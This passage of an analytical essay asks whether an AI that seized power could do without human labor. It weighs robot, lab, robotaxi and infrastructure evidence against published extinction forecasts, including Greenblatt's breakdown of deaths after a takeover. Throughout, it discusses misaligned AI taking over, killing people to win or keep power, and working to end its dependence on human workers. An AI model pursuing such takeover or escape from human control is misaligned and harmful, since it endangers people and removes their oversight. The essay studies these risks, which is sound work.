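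This result supports one part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, that a clever designer needs fewer experiments. The designer still needs some, and attaching to a target is a much smaller achievement than building a self-copying factory. The result matters for reach because it shows that AI could send a laboratory a shorter list of things to make, but it has no direct bearing on survival.

Automated laboratories can take over more of the handling. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had planned experiments on making proteins without living cells, and that robots in Ginkgo's laboratory had carried them out. The six rounds of experiments tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of production by about 40 percent. People still prepared, loaded and removed the chemicals.

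Such a laboratory runs one kind of experiment thousands of times, which suits problems with many possible recipes. Researchers who build something new often need an instrument that nobody has installed yet. The laboratory also gets its chemicals, plastic trays and spare parts from outside, so it speeds up research while people are alive but would soon stop if they died.

### Robots at work

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use worldwide. The number in use is close to the five million round-the-clock robots that could in principle replace 20 million workers, but nearly all existing robots are arms bolted to a floor, where they weld, move parts or assemble products. They can't walk to a broken pump, and most can't do anything their owner hasn't programmed.

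Warehouses with many robots still rely on people. Amazon deployed its millionth robot in 2025, when it employed about one and a half million people. Its robots mostly carry shelves and parcels through warehouses, while people pick, pack and repair.

Humanoids are the machines most likely to replace people in buildings designed for people, but manufacturers made only about 16,000 of them in 2025. One of the best-documented factory jobs was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots there had worked for about 1,250 hours in total and placed more than 90,000 metal parts in a fixture for welding. Their forearms failed more often than any other component. This is useful evidence on Lee's worry about durability. The robots did real work for months, but they did only one task and had engineers nearby to replace forearms.

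Other deployments are at an earlier stage. The news page *Robotics & physical AI*, from AIAIAI.FYI, lists an 18-month contract to test Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, in aircraft inspections at a US Air Force base. Inspection is closer to what an AI would need for survival than carrying boxes is, because an inspector has to notice what is wrong with a machine.

Robot software has also been less successful commercially than its test results might suggest. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, quotes the company saying that real-world applications "are not easy". In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence invites other companies to upload their own data and adapt its models to their robots. That should spread the technology faster, but the need for new data suggests that a customer with an unusual job can't just switch the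 robot on and describe the work. An AI that needed robots to do many unusual jobs, and had no staff, would have the same difficulty.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that Multiverse Computing shrank an earlier Physical Intelligence model by 60 percent, so that it runs on a small computer with eight gigabytes of memory. This would help an AI after communication networks had failed, because a robot could carry the computer and keep moving sensibly without a link to a data center. But in one test of unfamiliar tasks, the small model scored only 30.8 percent and the original 20.5 percent, so a robot controlled by either would be bad at repairing machines.

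### Driverless taxis in a power cut

Driverless taxis are probably the most capable robots in wide public use. Waymo, the American market leader, gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and about 450,000 by December 2025, doubling roughly every six months. If that rate had continued, it would have reached about 1.8 million a week by the end of 2026.

Growth like this is evidence that robots can spread quickly once they work, but getting them to work took a long time. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee recalled that Waymo's software already handled 99 percent of cases correctly about ten years earlier, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. A humanoid that succeeds in 56 percent of household trials may take as long to become reliable. It may also take less time to reach the market, because failing to fold a towel doesn't kill anyone, so companies can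 sell household robots that are much less reliable than a self-driving car.

The taxis also show how few people can supervise a large fleet. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 people were on duty at any time to advise its roughly 3,000 cars, or one person per 43 cars. These workers give guidance when the software has low confidence in a decision, but they don't steer the cars. Many more people clean, charge and repair the cars. Waymo has also paid delivery workers to close doors that passengers left open, because a car with an open door can't drive away.

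On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off electricity to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark light as a stop sign, and the company says they got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm, and so many requests came at once that the answers were delayed. Cars stopped in the road and blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

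This is close to a small test of the survival requirement. The cars could handle each dark traffic light, but a human service that the fleet had rarely needed failed when many things went wrong at once. Waymo has since changed its software to make the cars more decisive in blackouts, and an AI could similarly practise for such failures. But if everyone died, many rare problems would occur in the same week, including some that nobody had thought to practise for.

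Self-driving taxis add little to an AI's physical reach because they stay on mapped city roads. An AI that took control of them could hurt people there but not on an island without roads. During tests in 2026, models from several companies entered real outside computer systems. This shows that some models can get into distant machines, but they still depend on people to maintain those machines.

### The people who keep the machines running

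Chip plants have used automation for decades. Overhead carriers move wafers between machines, software chooses the order, and on many shifts technicians touch a wafer only when something has gone wrong. Yet TSMC's workforce grew from about 76,000 to about 84,000 during 2024, according to its annual reports. Many of these employees design processes, build new plants or work in offices, so fewer are needed just to keep the existing plants running. But an AI would need the workforce to shrink, and so far it is growing. As Cotra and Collier argued, companies use automation to make more chips, and so far that has meant hiring more people.

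TSMC's staff are only part of the workforce needed to make its chips. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, employs more than 40,000 people, some of whom work permanently at customers' plants to keep the machines running. An AI that had learned every job at TSMC would still have to learn the jobs at ASML and at the firms that supply its mirrors and lasers.

Data centers need far fewer people. A large one may have only one or two hundred permanent staff, and Microsoft has shown that servers can run for a while without anyone tending them. In 2018 it lowered a sealed cylinder containing 855 servers onto the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, and left it there for just over two years. Six of the servers failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar group on land. Microsoft's engineers suspected that the dry nitrogen inside the cylinder and the absence of people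 bumping into things had helped.

The cylinder provides some of the best direct evidence on how long computers last without maintenance. If servers kept failing at the same rate, more than 95 percent would still work after ten years. That makes rebuilding from salvage more plausible, because it suggests that a sealed store of computers could keep working long after people were gone, without robots to maintain it. But the experiment used ordinary servers, which give off much less heat than racks of AI chips. It also ran on electricity from the Orkney grid, which people maintained throughout.

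The amount of labor needed to generate electricity depends on the source. A typical American nuclear plant employs between 500 and 800 people, while many solar farms operate for weeks with nobody on site. An AI that expected to lose its human staff would have good reason to choose solar panels, even though a company might find a reactor more convenient because it runs day and night. Power lines are harder to automate than solar panels. The United States has roughly 120,000 power-line workers, and after Hurricane Milton in 2024 about 50,000 people, many of them from other states, helped restore power in Florida. Utilities use drones to find damage, but people in bucket trucks still repair most of it.

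## How the assumption changes estimates of extinction risk

Measurements of robots, chip plants and power lines help show how soon an AI could do without people. Estimating the probability of human extinction also requires judging how likely an AI is to take over and what it would do afterwards. Many people have published such estimates, but few say what they assume about robots, and several well-known surveys don't ask about extinction on its own.

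### A tournament about extinction

The best-known attempt to forecast extinction itself is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts in fields that bear on humanity's survival and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). The tournament had 169 forecasters (Karger 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). They gave probabilities, argued with one another for months and then revised them.

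The organizers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. This is a little easier to meet than the death of every human being, since a disease that killed everyone except 3,000 people on one island would count. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) lists the median answers for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The median was 0.38 percent for superforecasters, 3 percent for AI experts, 2 percent for experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75 percent for people who study existential risk in general. Individual answers varied far more. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

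Each forecaster had to decide for themselves what equipment AI would have by 2100. Their other answers hint at what they imagined. They also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 2.13 percent among superforecasters and 12 percent among AI experts. Dividing the median for extinction by this median is crude, but it suggests that superforecasters expected about one in six of these AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and AI experts about one in four. For diseases, the same calculation gives a figure below one in a hundred for superforecasters.

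Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that the difference may exist because an AI, unlike a pandemic, could deliberately hunt down survivors. If the forecasters had this in mind, they were assuming that AI would meet the reach requirement, probably with drones or robots. But this is a guess about their reasoning.

Superforecasters also placed about two thirds of the century's risk of an AI catastrophe after 2050. People who think AI can't cause a catastrophe until it has robots would answer that way, but so would people who expect software to improve slowly.

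*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither of the two groups changed the other's views much in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical. They disagreed about, among other things, whether killing every living person would remain difficult for an advanced AI. Their views were closer when the question covered a thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction.

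New evidence about robots may not settle the matter soon. The follow-up project looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change people's minds. The answer to one of the best questions would be expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic's and a typical worrier's risk estimates by only about 1.2 points.

People also struggle to state very small probabilities consistently. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent among people who answered in percentages, but roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, among those who answered in the form "1 in X". A difference that large could easily hide any effect that people's assumptions about robots had on their estimates.

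### What AI researchers said

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues ran the largest of these surveys, collecting answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

One question in this survey does assume that machines could do physical work. Researchers had to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, and then divide 100 percent among five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent. The definition of high-level machine intelligence requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so it covers mining, wiring and furnace repair as well as office work. But this only has to be feasible. A few excellent prototypes would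 meet the definition even if companies had not adopted them and people still did all the work in power stations.

Three further questions, none of which mentions robots, were more direct, and each went to a different random group. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 percent. The second asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10 percent. The third repeated the first with a limit of 100 years, and the median was again 5 percent.

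The narrowest cause received the highest median. This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to this outcome, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. But different people answered each question, and many probably rounded to 5 or 10 percent, so differences of this size mean very little.

These three questions also combine extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of ruling people forever but no chance of killing everyone would give the same answer as one who thinks it has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

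The estimate was 5 percent both in the question that assumes very capable machines and in the questions that don't. This doesn't show that researchers consider robots inessential, even though the assumption might have raised their estimate if they considered robots essential. Many of them may have had equally capable machines in mind for the direct questions, which also covered disempowerment.

The same researchers gave very different dates for automation depending on how the question was worded. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The researchers also forecast 39 more specific abilities, and 33 of them had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Wiring a house was among the abilities expected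 latest, and it is close to the work an AI would need done in a world without people.

### Newer forecasts

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round held in April and May 2026, in which panelists forecast when AGI would arrive. To count as AGI, a system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every "primarily non-physical" occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system existed. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

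A system could meet this definition while people still did every manual job in mines and chip plants. AI might therefore become able to survive without people much later than the forecast date of 2050. But it might be able to do office work before 2050. Experts on the panel expected AI to handle software tasks of up to 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success, by the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

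In a later round, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population, both from any source and directly caused by AI. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, but more than seven billion could survive. Without a second question about the survivors, the answers can't show whether panelists think an AI could reach everyone.

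| Forecast | Outcome | Assumption about robots | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 because of AI | Not stated | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023, long-run question | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Machines could do every task | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023, direct questions | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Not stated | 5% or 10% |
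| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Arrival of AGI, if it comes by 2100 | Physical jobs excluded | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

### An argument that came up once

People rarely mention robots when they explain their views on extinction aloud, either. *Why They Disagree* uses language models to extract arguments about AI from nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview program. The episodes date from 2018 to March 2026 and include many prominent optimists and pessimists.

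The catalog of arguments about existential risk contains 38 optimistic ones and 32 pessimistic ones. Only one speaker argued that AI couldn't cause extinction because it depended on human infrastructure. Ten speakers said there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, eight said the real danger was human misuse, and five said AI lacked the evolved drives that make people seek dominance. Two others argued that advanced AI needs huge computing facilities that take years to build, which would give society time to react, and another argued that Earth doesn't have enough energy and materials for a runaway AI.

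The pessimists also skipped the physical step. Their most common argument, made by twelve speakers, starts with an AI that is far more capable than people and has goals that leave no room for them. The AI then seeks resources and protects itself, and humanity dies out. None of the twelve explained who would then repair the power lines the AI would need.

Guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample of people who have thought about the problem, and an argument can be good even if few people make it. Still, the analysis gives some reason to expect that evidence could help resolve disagreements. About two thirds of the basic disagreements over existential risk were about what causes what or what will happen, as is the dispute over whether an AI would stop working without its maintainers. Only about 11 percent were about values.

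### Greenblatt's breakdown

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt breaks down in unusual detail how people might die. Assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken over, he guesses that there is about a 25 percent chance of extinction and that, on average, about 50 percent of the people then alive would die. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

Greenblatt defines extinction as everyone dying within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. He doesn't count people as dead if they freely choose to live on as computer copies, but he does if an AI alters them beyond recognition against their will. An AI that took over without robots would have those 300 years to get them built, so Greenblatt doesn't need to assume that they exist at the start.

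His estimate has three parts:

- Industrial expansion that makes the planet unlivable adds 15 percentage points.
- The takeover itself adds 5, because killing people might help an AI win power or keep it. He thinks weaker AIs would have more reason to do this, since they would be less sure of winning otherwise.
- Active motives add 4. An AI trained on human data might end up wanting something specific done to people, including killing them.

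These add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. For the average number of deaths, he guesses that about 35 percent of people would die in the cases where humanity survives:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

If AI could never acquire robots or automated factories, the 15 points for industrial expansion would disappear. At most 9 points would remain, and probably fewer, because an AI that still needed human workers would have a strong reason not to kill them all. So about three fifths of Greenblatt's estimate depends directly on physical-world capability. The estimate would fall this much only if AI lacked robots and automated factories for nearly all of the 300 years.

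### The cost of sparing people

Greenblatt's figure for industrial expansion is only 15 percent because he thinks the AIs would probably have some reason to keep people alive, and that a very weak reason could be enough.

Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI that plans to spread through space would lose very little from such a delay. By one common estimate, about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies move out of range each year as the universe expands, so a month's delay would put about one part in 60 billion out of reach. Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would reduce the resources the AIs eventually have by well under a billionth in total. A billionth of today's world economy is a little over $100,000 a year.

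An AI might pay this price because its training left it with some slight concern for people. It might also do so as part of a trade, for example with aliens who would rather humanity survived. Greenblatt even includes acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive of one kind or another, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough:

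0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

The chance that people are safe from industrial expansion is then about 70 percent. He raises it slightly because some AIs might care a lot about people and others might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including the 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

An AI might not act on a small motive. It might be impatient and care more about next month than about distant galaxies. It might also never get around to something so unimportant to it, just as people and organizations usually neglect small, easy goals unrelated to their main work.

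Competition is a more serious problem, because a month matters much more in a race than in the long run. Suppose two rival AIs control industries of equal size, and one pauses for a month to protect people. The rival ends up about 6 percent larger if both industries double every year, but twice as large if they double every month, a lead that might decide a war. Sparing people therefore puts an AI at a greater disadvantage as factories get faster, unless the AIs can agree to wait together.

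An AI that acts on a motive to spare humans might still not save everyone. Greenblatt notes that it could destroy the biosphere while keeping some humans in a shelter. It could also scan people's brains and run them as software, using perhaps a trillionth of its resources. If it did so without their consent, he would count them as dead.

A commenter on the notes accepts the structure of this argument but gives only a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AIs would care about people even a little. He thinks that training an AI to value real human beings, rather than a crude imitation of them, would require most of the skill needed to prevent the takeover. This change alone would raise Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction through industry from 15 percent to about 85. Both estimates make the same assumptions about robots. An AI's goals matter more than its initial equipment once it has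 all the power and plenty of time.

### Levin's reply and MIRI's view

Levin expects rebellious AI to behave less rationally than Greenblatt expects. He also disagrees with Greenblatt about intermediate death tolls, because he thinks a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone.

One of his reasons is that people would resist desperately if they learned that an AI was about to boil the oceans. Either they would defeat it early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Billions could die by accident while the rest survived only if the AI cared enough about people to avoid a violent takeover but not enough to mind killing them as a side effect.

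He adds that defences tend to hold for a while and then collapse. Hospitals, for example, keep deaths low in a pandemic until they have too many patients, after which deaths can rise more than tenfold. He also compares an AI takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share, such as 35 or 50 percent.

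The comparison with airliners leaves out the reach requirement. Everyone on an airliner is in the same place and hits the ground at the same speed, but humanity is spread over a planet. Disasters that affect large, scattered populations often kill an intermediate share. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, though it applies best to an AI that people could still threaten. If an AI had effectively all power, as Greenblatt assumes, it might be able to contain people with little effort.

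Levin's overall forecast, which doesn't assume a takeover, divides into three outcomes:

- There is a 29 percent chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions.
- There is an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people.
- There is a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent.

He says that if a takeover happened, about 89 percent of people would die on average, which sounds far worse than Greenblatt's 50. Part of the gap may come from what each of them counts as a takeover. Levin's number follows if takeover means only the first two outcomes, and if the second kills about half of humanity:

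(0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

This would leave out takeovers that killed hardly anyone, which Greenblatt considers quite possible. Including them would lower Levin's average. His 29 percent also includes outcomes in which a few people survive in a zoo, so it isn't purely an estimate of extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI are much more pessimistic than Greenblatt. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They consider survival a remote possibility, like drinking poison and living because a brilliant doctor invents a cure. They expect the AI to use up the Earth for its own ends.

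An AI that uses up the Earth would have enormous industrial capacity, so this prediction is about what happens after AI gains physical-world capability. Someone could accept it completely and still think extinction is nearly impossible before then. In that case, they would disagree with Lee and other sceptics mostly about timing.

### A calculation with a deadline

An example with invented numbers shows how much those dates can matter. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI takes over by some date. Suppose also that if it takes over and can do without people, there is a 50 percent chance that it causes extinction by the same date. If it can't do without people, it doesn't cause extinction. Let *S* be the chance that AI is self-sufficient by then. The risk of extinction by that date is

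0.20 × *S* × 0.50

The risk is 5 percent if *S* is 50 percent and 1 percent if *S* is 10 percent. These values of *S* roughly match the forecasts of Cotra and Lee, though Cotra's covers ten years and Lee's covers twenty. Two people who agree completely about how AI behaves could therefore still give estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of five.

Without a deadline for extinction, *S* becomes 1 in both cases if an AI that has taken over eventually becomes self-sufficient. Both risks then become 10 percent, even though neither person has changed their mind about robots. The fivefold difference came entirely from their disagreement about whether extinction would happen before the deadline.

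The 50 percent figure is just as open to dispute. The following table instead uses Greenblatt's 25 percent and 95 percent, which represents "overwhelmingly more likely". Greenblatt's estimate is for extinction within 300 years, so it may be too high for the columns with an earlier deadline.

| Chance of extinction after takeover, if AI can do without people | *S* = 10% | *S* = 50% | No deadline |
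|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 95% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 19% |

The estimates range from 0.5 to 19 percent, even though the chance of takeover is the same in each. Anyone who quotes a single probability of extinction should therefore state the deadline they are using.

The argument about robots matters less when the deadline is distant. Lee's median of fifty years implies an even chance of self-sufficiency by about 2076. For 2100, he might say 60 percent, while someone with Cotra's expectations might say 95, giving risks of 6 and 9.5 percent. In the tournament, which also used 2100, the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. A disagreement like the one between Cotra and Lee would explain only a small part of that gap, though it could explain most of a gap that large if the deadline were in the 2030s.

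### Routes that don't need self-sufficiency

So far the calculation has assumed that an AI which still needs people can't cause extinction. But it might do so recklessly, or by a method that keeps working after the AI has stopped, such as the heat-trapping gases in the RAND study. Suppose such routes have a 5 percent chance of success after a takeover if the AI isn't self-sufficient. The risk by the deadline becomes

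0.20 × (*S* × 0.50 + (1 − *S*) × 0.05)

This gives 5.5 percent when *S* is 50 percent and 1.9 percent when *S* is 10 percent. The higher figure barely changes, but the lower one nearly doubles. For people who expect robots to arrive late, pathogens and other methods that don't require robots therefore make up a larger share of the risk, almost half in the 1.9 percent case.

### When the numbers depend on one another

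Multiplying the chance of takeover by *S* assumes that takeover and AI self-sufficiency are independent, which is unlikely to be true. Rapid progress in software would make both more likely. A self-sufficient AI would also have robots to use in a takeover, and workers couldn't stop it by refusing to run its power stations.

Suppose instead that the chance of takeover by the deadline is 34 percent if AI is self-sufficient and 6 percent if it isn't. When *S* is 50 percent, the overall chance of takeover is still 20 percent, but the risk of extinction rises from 5 percent to 8.5 percent. When *S* is 10 percent, the chance of takeover falls to 8.8 percent and the risk of extinction to 1.7 percent. These extinction figures leave out the routes that don't need self-sufficiency. A shortage of robots would then reduce the risk of takeover as well as the risk of extinction.

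The opposite dependence is also possible. Companies and governments might let AI run mines and power stations mainly after they had good evidence that it was safe. Self-sufficient AI would then be most common in scenarios where a takeover was least likely, and the simple calculation would overstate the risk.

Removing the deadline also assumes that an AI keeps its power for as long as it needs people. Suppose that people had a 5 percent chance each year of taking back control while the AI still depended on them. The AI would have about a 60 percent chance of keeping control for ten years, but only about an 8 percent chance for fifty. The eventual risk of extinction would fall from 10 percent to about 6 percent if the AI needed ten more years of human labor, and to less than 1 percent if it needed fifty. However, an AI in charge would have a strong reason to shorten the period when it depended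 on people.
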